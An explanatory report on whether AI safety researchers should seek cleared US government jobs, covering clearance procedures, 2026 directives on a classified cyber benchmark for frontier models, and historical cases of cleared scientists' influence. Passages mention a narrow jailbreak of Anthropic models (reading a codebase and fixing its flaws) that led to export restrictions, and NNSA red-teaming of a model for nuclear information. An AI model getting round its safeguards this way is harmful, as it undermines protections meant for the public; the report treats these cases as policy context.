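# Whether AI safety researchers should seek security-cleared government roles

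## What a security clearance is and which AI jobs need one

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. US agencies grant clearances to civil servants, military personnel and employees of private contractors, but only for jobs that require access to classified information. For most of the history of AI safety research (the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm), clearances were rarely an issue because the work happened at universities, nonprofits and companies. In 2026, two White House directives gave intelligence and defence agencies a large share of the government's work on AI security. Researchers who want to influence that work now have to decide whether to seek cleared jobs.

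A researcher who has published for years on the risks of advanced AI might get an offer from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cybersecurity. A colleague might get an offer from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, for a post that involves no classified material. Both would study what new models can do and how dangerous they are. The NSA recruit would also see intelligence that the CAISI recruit never will, and would accept secrecy duties that last long after the job ends. Whether that trade is a good one depends partly on administrative facts that are easy to get wrong.

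### Levels, need to know and sponsors

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Intelligence agencies further restrict material that could reveal their sources and methods, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and grant access to it one compartment at a time. Intelligence work usually requires a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, written TS/SCI. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, calls its clearances L and Q. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) lists L in the same current investigative tier as Confidential and Secret, and Q in the same tier as Top Secret and SCI.

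Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance sees only the classified material that their job requires, not everything at their clearance level. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND, 2026) separates eligibility, the finding that a person meets the standards, from access. Access also requires a position that calls for it, a need to see the particular information, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a security briefing. An NSA analyst who studies foreign AI chips might never learn how an American model performed on a classified test in the same building.

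Many more people are eligible for access to classified information than have it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 eligible people across the government on 1 October 2019, including 1,384,060 at Top Secret, but only 2,949,756 of those eligible were "in access". The number eligible had peaked at 5.1 million in fiscal year 2013, according to *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (Aftergood, 2021). More recent figures cover only the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. About 5.5 million people there were eligible in early fiscal year 2026 and between 2.2 and 2.4 million were in access, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. The eligible group includes people who have left their posts, so it is much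 larger than the cleared workforce.

An agency or contractor with a cleared position to fill has to sponsor a person and request the clearance for them. A researcher therefore can't get cleared in advance to keep the option open, or easily find out whether they would pass. After someone leaves a cleared job, the clearance goes inactive, but they stay eligible for a set period, which can make the next cleared job easier to start.

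### From conditional offer to continuous vetting

The process begins with a conditional job offer. The applicant then completes a long questionnaire that covers, among other things, past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and police records. For decades this has been Standard Form 86, but the government has started to replace it with a simpler form. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, counts just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, with full use planned for September 2027. Most people who apply soon will fill out the old form. Walsh and colleagues advise complete answers on either form, because an omission can do more damage than the fact itself.

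The background investigation follows an initial screening. Investigators check records, interview the applicant if the level of vetting requires it, and may speak to former employers, friends and neighbours. According to GAO, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95% of federal background investigations. About two dozen other agencies, including several intelligence agencies, run their own.

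Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies use a polygraph, though most agencies do not. Some also add a medical or psychological examination. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a careers page, tells applicants to expect polygraph questions about crime, illegal drugs, false statements on security forms, espionage, sabotage, terrorism and leaks of classified information.

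An adjudicator then decides whether the applicant is eligible, using 13 published guidelines and any extra requirements the agency sets. Most agencies decide their own employees' cases, but the Defense Department is so large that DCSA makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

Cleared staff are still monitored after approval. They used to be reinvestigated every several years, but at the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. It now enrols people in continuous vetting, which means automated record checks for as long as they hold the position. They must also report changes in their own lives. The checks generate alerts that can take a long time to resolve. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained to DCSA in 2026 that an open alert can stop an employee from moving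 to a new contract or program, and that nobody could tell them when it would be resolved.

### How long it takes

Official figures for processing times measure different things, and people often quote them as though they were interchangeable.

| Applicants | Period | Cases counted | Secret tier | Top Secret tier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security positions across the executive branch | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days | Performance Accountability Council |
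| The same positions, projected | April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 82 days | 146 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Defense contractors | Mid-2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs, from DCSA data |
| Intelligence agencies, whole hiring process | Undated | Average | No separate figure | 9–12 months for all applicants | U.S. Intelligence Community |

The contractor figures look far worse mainly because they include the slowest tenth of cases, which can raise an average a lot. They also cover a different population. Of the 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, the investigation takes 97 and adjudication 126, so less than half the wait is over when the investigation ends.

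The executive-branch processing time for the Top Secret tier was 220 days in the summer of 2025. It has since fallen but is still about double the government's target of 75 days, and the backlog at DCSA grew again in the spring of 2026.

There is reason to doubt all of these numbers. When GAO checked timeliness data from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024, it found that 86% of the data was inaccurate. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the true times. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method starting with fiscal year 2025 data. But the Performance Accountability Council has since published two different figures for Top Secret background investigations in January to March 2026. It first reported 57 days, then 90 days in its next report, both for the fastest 90% of cases. Part of the gap may be because the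 first figure described the end of the quarter.

The best planning figure for the NSA recruit is the intelligence agencies' own estimate of nine to twelve months. An existing clearance may not shorten the wait. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency with new AI duties, also has a queue of prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

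About 80% of people in federal vetting can start work before the process finishes, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They start on a preliminary determination, an early decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The figure is a poor guide to the odds for a Top Secret post because it covers all kinds of workers, including those in low-risk jobs at the Department of Agriculture, and because agencies' reporting is incomplete.

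A new hire who starts work before the investigation is finished needs an interim clearance to see classified information. An agency can grant one while the investigation continues and withdraw it if the investigation finds a problem. Under the federal rule for contractors, an interim Secret clearance gives access to ordinary Secret material but not to SCI, nuclear weapons data or some cryptographic and NATO information. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to ordinary Top Secret material, and to the nuclear, cryptographic and NATO categories up to the Secret level. The agency that controls the SCI decides whether to allow interim access to it, so someone joining an intelligence agency cannot count on getting it.

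### Citizenship

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. A green card is not enough, which rules out many AI researchers who live in the United States. As a narrow exception, Executive Order 12968, from 1995, lets an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project when the agency has a compelling reason. The person may see only information that the United States could release to their home country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life. This access is not a clearance, and it is too limited to support most careers.

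Dual citizens are eligible for a clearance. Walsh and colleagues stress that the guidelines contain no blacklist of countries and no longer require anyone to give up a second passport. Harvard Law School warns in undated careers advice that dual citizenship with certain countries, such as Iran, can make approval virtually impossible. Both can be true because adjudicators use judgment and each agency may add its own requirements.

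### Which AI jobs need a clearance

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* is the best public overview of the field. Horizon recruits technical and policy experts and places them in federal offices, so its enthusiasm for these jobs deserves slightly less weight, but its description of who does what is careful.

In practice, the NSA and most of the intelligence community require employees to hold a clearance, often TS/SCI with a polygraph. A researcher needs one to analyse foreign AI programs from intelligence reports or to help the NSA decide which models have dangerous cyber capabilities.

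At the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the White House, the need for a clearance depends on the job. Energy's national laboratories do a lot of open science on their supercomputers, but Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia also have classified facilities and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. At Defense, a research manager who funds university work on the robustness of AI systems may need less access than a colleague who plans cyber operations. White House staff who handle national security need high clearances, but some who work on science policy may not. Needs also vary at CISA, judging by its queue of hires.

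Many other government posts need no clearance. Horizon's examples include some of the work at CAISI, parts of the Treasury, and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Congress also employs many people without clearances. Members of Congress are not vetted for clearances, and their offices seek them only for the limited number of staff who handle classified matters, many of them on the intelligence and armed services committees. A staff member who drafts AI legislation can often do the whole job using public sources and unclassified briefings.

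The agency's name is therefore only a rough guide to the vetting a job requires. The Treasury, for instance, helps lead a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skills, so two people hired there to work on AI could need quite different vetting. Agencies set each position's risk and sensitivity levels based on its duties, and the job announcement normally states them. A candidate should check the announcement first, then ask the hiring manager whether the level is likely to change.

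### Public trust checks

A CAISI recruit will be vetted, as every federal employee is. Positions in which misconduct could do real harm to government operations or public confidence are labeled "public trust", and the check for them assesses whether someone's character and conduct suit the job. People often mistake this check for a low-level clearance, but it gives no access to classified information and doesn't involve signing a nondisclosure agreement for classified material.

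The investigation can be just as deep, though. The tiers GAO describes group high-risk public trust positions with Top Secret and moderate-risk ones with Secret. Continuous vetting is also spreading to these jobs, and by mid-2026 it covered 54% of people in nonsensitive public trust positions. Citizenship can matter too, since a 1976 executive order reserves most competitive civil service jobs for US citizens and nationals. A researcher in an unclassified post avoids the secrecy that comes with a clearance, and usually the polygraph, but may still face an investigator's interview.

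### What pulls each way

The NSA job would give a researcher access to evidence that only cleared people see and a place near decisions that outsiders learn of late or never. Some agencies with major duties under the 2026 directives have only a handful of full-time AI staff, according to Horizon, so one more expert can noticeably change what an office can do. Eligibility for a clearance also helps with later government jobs.

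A recruit to the cleared job waits months for a clearance that may be refused, while investigators look into their past writing, friendships and affiliations. Need-to-know rules may then let them see less than they hoped. They also lose the freedom to publish findings, criticise policy and speak to the press and lawmakers in their own name. Many cleared staff must submit their writing to the government before publication, even after they leave. The CAISI recruit avoids most of these drawbacks but works further from the classified evidence, in a unit whose share of AI testing was in doubt in 2026. A political shift in Washington can change what either office does and whom it will hire.

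## Which AI decisions are made with classified information

The main AI decision that US officials now make with classified information is whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous enough to require special handling. Cleared staff also study foreign AI programs, attempts to steal American models, and how much a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Legislators mostly write AI law without classified evidence, and companies need no clearance to decide what to train and release. Officials also keep a lot of unclassified information private, and a clearance doesn't guarantee access to it.

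### How the government judges a model

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a category, "covered frontier model", for highly advanced AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the test together. They had 60 days to set the threshold and create a "classified benchmarking process", a standard way to measure what models can do in cyber operations. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

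The NSA director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials. Neither the Treasury nor Commerce is on that list. The order's wording is not entirely clear about whether the director rules on individual models, the threshold, or both. Horizon takes it to mean individual models. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it.

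Companies can't opt out of this part. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the label depends on a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

Government access to a company's models falls under the voluntary half of the order, so the company can refuse it. A developer may ask officials whether a model still in development would count as covered. It may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).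 The order creates no power to license models or block their release.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models" but did not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

A cleared researcher in the right office could therefore see the test questions, the results and the threshold, and argue about all of them. AI safety researchers know how to do this work. Testers can badly underestimate a model if they prompt it poorly or give it the wrong tools, and outside experts can't catch that mistake in a benchmark they have never seen. One good cleared evaluator might therefore matter more here than in a field where many others can check the work.

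### The August framework

The rules for voluntary sharing are also secret, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. Officials finished the rules by the early August deadline but declined to publish them. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

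Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, officials from several offices would take part, and the government would keep each model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The White House encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. Officials would then avoid testing a model that will change, but they would review it after the developer had made most of the important choices.

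It is unclear how firmly companies committed to the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that those at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia sent representatives, and that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Most likely, the big developers accepted terms that nobody outside the meeting can hold them to.

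Members of Congress attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the White House framework for testing AI models, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

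A clearance would not have solved this problem for most people. An uncleared policy employee at one of the invited companies probably knew more about the framework in August than a cleared analyst in an unrelated part of the NSA did.

### Who does what

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a companion directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The two divide the work as follows. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau is also included because it acted in June, though neither document assigned it a task.

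| Body | Source of the task | Main work on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Both directives | Helps build the cyber benchmark; its director designates covered models; helps companies protect their models |
| Treasury | Executive order | Helps build the benchmark; leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| CISA | Executive order | Helps build the benchmark; directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies |
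| NIST, including CAISI | Executive order | Advises on the benchmark and the voluntary framework |
| National Cyber Director and White House science office | Both directives | Advise on the benchmark and designations; review agencies' plans |
| Director of National Intelligence | NSPM-11 | Leads intelligence work on foreign AI |
| Energy Department | NSPM-11 and earlier duties | Tests models for nuclear risk; helps plan secure computing facilities |
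| Defense Department, apart from the NSA | Both directives | Defends its own systems; revises its rules on autonomous weapons; buys and adapts models |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce | Neither directive | Administers export controls on chips and, since June 2026, on some models |

An agency's place in the table is a poor guide to how much it can do. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director, according to Horizon, and the National Cyber Director has only a few dozen staff. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until early 2026. The NSA has a much stronger technical staff, which is one reason so much of the work went there. Horizon expects the division of labour to keep changing, so the interesting work could move to another agency while a researcher waits nine months for a clearance.

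### Intelligence on foreign AI and threats to American models

Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including chips, models and other governments' policies. The gap between what insiders and outsiders know may be widest here. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open model, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know much about unreleased ones or about how many smuggled chips a laboratory has.

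That information bears directly on AI safety policy. Many arguments against slowing down AI development in the United States assume that China is close behind and would not slow down too. A cleared analyst could check those assumptions against better evidence, although that evidence might be thin.

The NSA publishes some of what it learns. Its *News & Highlights* page (2026) lists an 8 September warning that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The NSA generally doesn't release the intelligence behind such warnings.

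Protecting models from theft is also partly classified work. Trump told the NSA's AI Security Center and several other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. They may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, strengthen data centres and run joint red-team exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A security researcher at an AI company may know its systems far better than the NSA does but may lack the NSA's intelligence about who is trying to break in.

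NSPM-11 also has a classified annex, due within 90 days. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels", and officials may publish some of these methods. The memorandum also prioritises research on reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers study. But the stated purpose is to fulfil military and intelligence missions, so a researcher mainly concerned about losing human control over AI should ask how much of the job would address that concern.

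### Nuclear, chemical and biological tests

Testing AI models for nuclear risk is the clearest example of safety work that requires a clearance. To judge whether a model has given useful instructions for a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is classified.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA experts red-teamed the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model to see whether it would disclose dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Horizon says without qualification that the test was the first evaluation of its kind.

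After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA developed a classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The secret knowledge behind it stayed with the government, but the classifier could protect a commercial product. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group.

The Energy Department now leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and coordinates with other agencies on chemical and biological threats, according to *AI*, a department page on its national security work. In the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration asks for money partly because its limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security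 threats". Developers release new models every few months, so most users may have moved to a newer model by the time a slow test is finished.

Other agencies have also taken up classified testing. In May, NIST (2026) announced that new agreements between CAISI and AI companies support testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Experts from other agencies may join the evaluations through a task force that CAISI convenes.

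### How CAISI lost its public role

A month before the executive order, CAISI looked like the natural centre for government testing. The Commerce Department had created it in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "censorship and regulations" would no longer limit innovators, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The unit kept testing and publishing, reporting on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and on a newer DeepSeek model in May 2026.

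The executive order left NIST, CAISI's parent agency, with only an advisory role, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention the Commerce Department. On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The story cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

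The pause was still in force five months later. In November an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had hired a director in April and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The unit had also been given its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its counterpart.

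Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Both could happen, because a unit whose results go only to the White House may have more influence there while the public learns nothing from it.

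This weakens one of the main attractions of the unclassified job. While the halt lasts, CAISI recruits, like NSA recruits, cannot expect their test results to be published.

### The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's most forceful action against an AI model in the summer of 2026 did not involve the new benchmark. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

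Mythos was available to selected users. Fable, a version with more safeguards, had become generally available that same week, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same and that defenders did this every day. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its argument, and outsiders could not check it against the government's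 evidence.

Commerce most likely relied on its power to "inform" a company privately, by letter, that an export needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. The government did not publish the order or its reasons.

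In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

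A cleared expert in the right office might have persuaded colleagues that the jailbreak was minor, or might have known that it was worse than Anthropic believed. But this episode doesn't prove that AI safety needs more cleared experts. The decision came from a department with only an advisory role in the new testing system, under an export law, and nothing public shows that anyone at the NSA had a say. A researcher who had joined the NSA to influence this kind of decision might have had no part in it and no advance notice of it.

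The episode also changes the choice companies face under the voluntary August framework. A company can still withhold a model from the government, but it now knows that the government can make it withdraw the model without notice.

### What officials, legislators and companies still decide without classified evidence

Congress has not passed a law letting the government require reviews of AI models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Whether to pass one is probably the field's most consequential open question, and legislators can debate it using public evidence. The administration also asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. Congress had not done so when SecureWorld examined the order, so state legislatures could still regulate AI. Anyone can read and criticise state and federal AI bills and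 offer to testify on them.

Export policy is only partly public. The Commerce Department publishes its general rules on chips, and in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's limits on the spread of AI technology. Its letters to individual companies are private and often come before a public rule. Intelligence may influence both the rules and the letters. Outside researchers can still do a lot of work on export policy, because the effects of a chip rule are visible in prices, sales and the models that Chinese companies release.

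Companies make most of the decisions that determine how safe a model is: what to train it on, which safeguards to add, and whether to release it. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News noted. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply. These decisions may be as hard for the public to see as anything at the NSA, but researchers take part in them by working for the company.

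### The case for civilian, published tests

Some secrecy about AI testing is reasonable. The NNSA, for example, should not publish its nuclear questions. A detailed public report on which model is best at hacking power stations would help attackers, and developers who had seen a benchmark could train their models to do well on it.

These reasons cover only part of what the government has stopped publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued for publishing the rest in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), which he sent to two White House officials in June. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the officials to let CAISI work alongside it and, "to the extent possible", publish. He argued that other researchers build on open findings, and that businesses had been able to avoid unsafe Chinese models because CAISI had publicly described their weaknesses. A hospital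 choosing software can't use an NSA assessment that stays classified.

OpenAI and others in the industry have also argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, according to Horizon. OpenAI has a stake in this, since the government would be testing its models. But companies have to hand over their most valuable property for these tests, and they may hand it over more willingly to a standards agency they have worked with for years than to a spy agency.

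Publication also lets people find mistakes. The Brennan Center, in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. When a result is classified, the public cannot check it, so even people who trust the administration cannot prove the critics wrong.

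Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the benchmark classified and add a check from outside the agencies that run it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the evaluation standards, while NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The extra step would take time, which is a drawback when the whole review lasts at most 30 days. The assessors would presumably still need clearances, so the plan would create cleared jobs for AI researchers outside the agencies that make the final decision.

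## Whether scientists with clearances have changed government decisions

Cleared scientists have changed some important government decisions, mostly by helping presidents and cabinet secretaries do what they already wanted. When those leaders wanted something else, the advice usually failed, and some scientists got further by arguing in public. Most of the good evidence concerns American weapons and military technology between 1945 and 1973. Many of the secret papers from those years are now declassified, and the people involved have had time to write about them.

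### How access can become influence

Senior officials usually have plenty of information, but their subordinates select it and write the list of options. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) point out that a report passes through many people on its way up, each of whom can delete something and few of whom have anything worthwhile to add. They thought that outside advisers helped mainly by analysing and criticising the information officials already had.

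A cleared AI researcher could affect a decision in several ways:

- They could draft the options. An official with an hour to choose between three plans rarely asks for a fourth. The researcher would need a job in the office that writes the memo, and enough seniority that colleagues don't rewrite the draft.
- They could catch a technical error, such as a test that makes a dangerous model look harmless. A junior person can do this, but only with access to the details and a boss who will listen to bad news.
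- They could design the test. Whoever picks the tasks and the threshold for the NSA's cyber benchmark will settle many later arguments about particular models. The researcher would have to join before the team makes those choices.
- They could be the person an official already trusts when a decision comes suddenly. That trust can take years to build, and it is worth little once either of them changes jobs.

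Harvey Brooks, a physicist who advised several presidents, thought an adviser's most important role might be as a go-between for specialists and generalist politicians. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours similarly says in *Working in US AI policy* (2019) that elected officials rely on specialists to help set goals as well as carry them out. That makes influence plausible. 80,000 Hours could not check the accounts officials gave it of their own successes, but the historical cases are easier to test.

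### The atomic bomb

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, knew about the weapon years before the public did, but few influenced how the government used it.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached the most senior leaders. In 1944 admirers arranged for him to meet Churchill and Roosevelt, and Bohr urged an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. Roosevelt was interested in talking to Stalin about the bomb, according to von Hippel (2024) in *Not just Oppenheimer*. Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

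The next attempt came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. On 2 June 1945 its director, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff on the government's plans. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity in response, and nine days later a committee under the physicist James Franck had finished a report.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, since other countries might need just three or four to overcome its lead. It also argued that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would make it very hard to persuade those countries to accept international control of the weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, within the range the report had forecast.

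The report went to the committee advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson, which asked four senior scientists (Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton) whether any demonstration was as likely to make Japan surrender as bombing its cities. They answered that they could propose none. Whoever wrote that question had more influence than the seven people who wrote the report. As von Hippel notes, the question left out what the Soviet Union would learn from a surprise attack, which was much of the Franck group's case.

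In July the physicist Leo Szilard tried to reach the president directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 69 co-signers from the Chicago laboratory. Compton passed it to an army officer, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves wanted to keep it from Truman and held it until August. One of Stimson's assistants then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

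Both groups in Chicago had the facts but could legally share them only through people who disagreed with them. The four scientists with better access did not share the groups' view. Scientists with clearances do not necessarily advocate caution, and the same will be true of AI experts.

Some of the same scientists had more success a few months later, when they campaigned in public. The War Department backed a bill that younger physicists feared would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass it quickly. The younger scientists opened a small office in Washington, briefed journalists and members of Congress, and helped to stall the bill. Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

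### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

By 1949 Oppenheimer had about as much access as a scientist could get. He chaired the General Advisory Committee, the outside experts who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. That October, two months after the Soviet test, the committee considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

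All eight members present opposed the programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to ask other countries to renounce it as well. Most of the five commissioners also opposed a crash programme. But the military and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

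The committee was right to doubt that the existing design would work. But in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, which the United States tested the next year. This removed the committee's technical objection, and the committee's moral objection had not persuaded the president, who alone could decide. Because the argument was almost entirely secret, the advisers could not seek public support.

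The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and in June 1954 voted 4–1 against restoring it. It's hard to say how much of this was punishment for his advice. The board that heard the case found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, but most of the commissioners said they based their decision on defects in his character and on his associations, which included many communists. In 2022 the Energy Department, which inherited the commission's work, voided the decision because the process was flawed.

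When Oppenheimer lost his clearance, he lost access to the secret material his job depended on. Whatever the commissioners' motives, other advisers could see that this could happen even to a man who had led the bomb project. An adviser who works without a clearance can keep making an argument after officials reject it.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Scientists had their greatest influence in Washington after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in the White House that year. Its 18 members met for two days a month, and it had about a dozen specialist panels. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who served two four-year terms, writes in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that all the members held high-level clearances.

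The secret advice of an earlier panel may be the clearest success among these cases. In 1955 a group under Edwin Land, the inventor of instant photography, proposed the U-2 spy plane and the first satellites that photographed the ground and returned the film. Eisenhower wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was preparing a surprise attack, and Land's group offered a way to find out. The government did not declassify the first of those satellites until 1995.

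PSAC also delayed a national missile defence for years. After Sputnik, the Army and the Air Force both wanted to build systems to shoot down incoming missiles. Eisenhower consulted his scientists and refused because the technology was inadequate. John F. Kennedy attacked that decision in his 1960 campaign, but Primack and von Hippel recount that once he was president, his own science advisers quickly convinced him that Eisenhower had been right.

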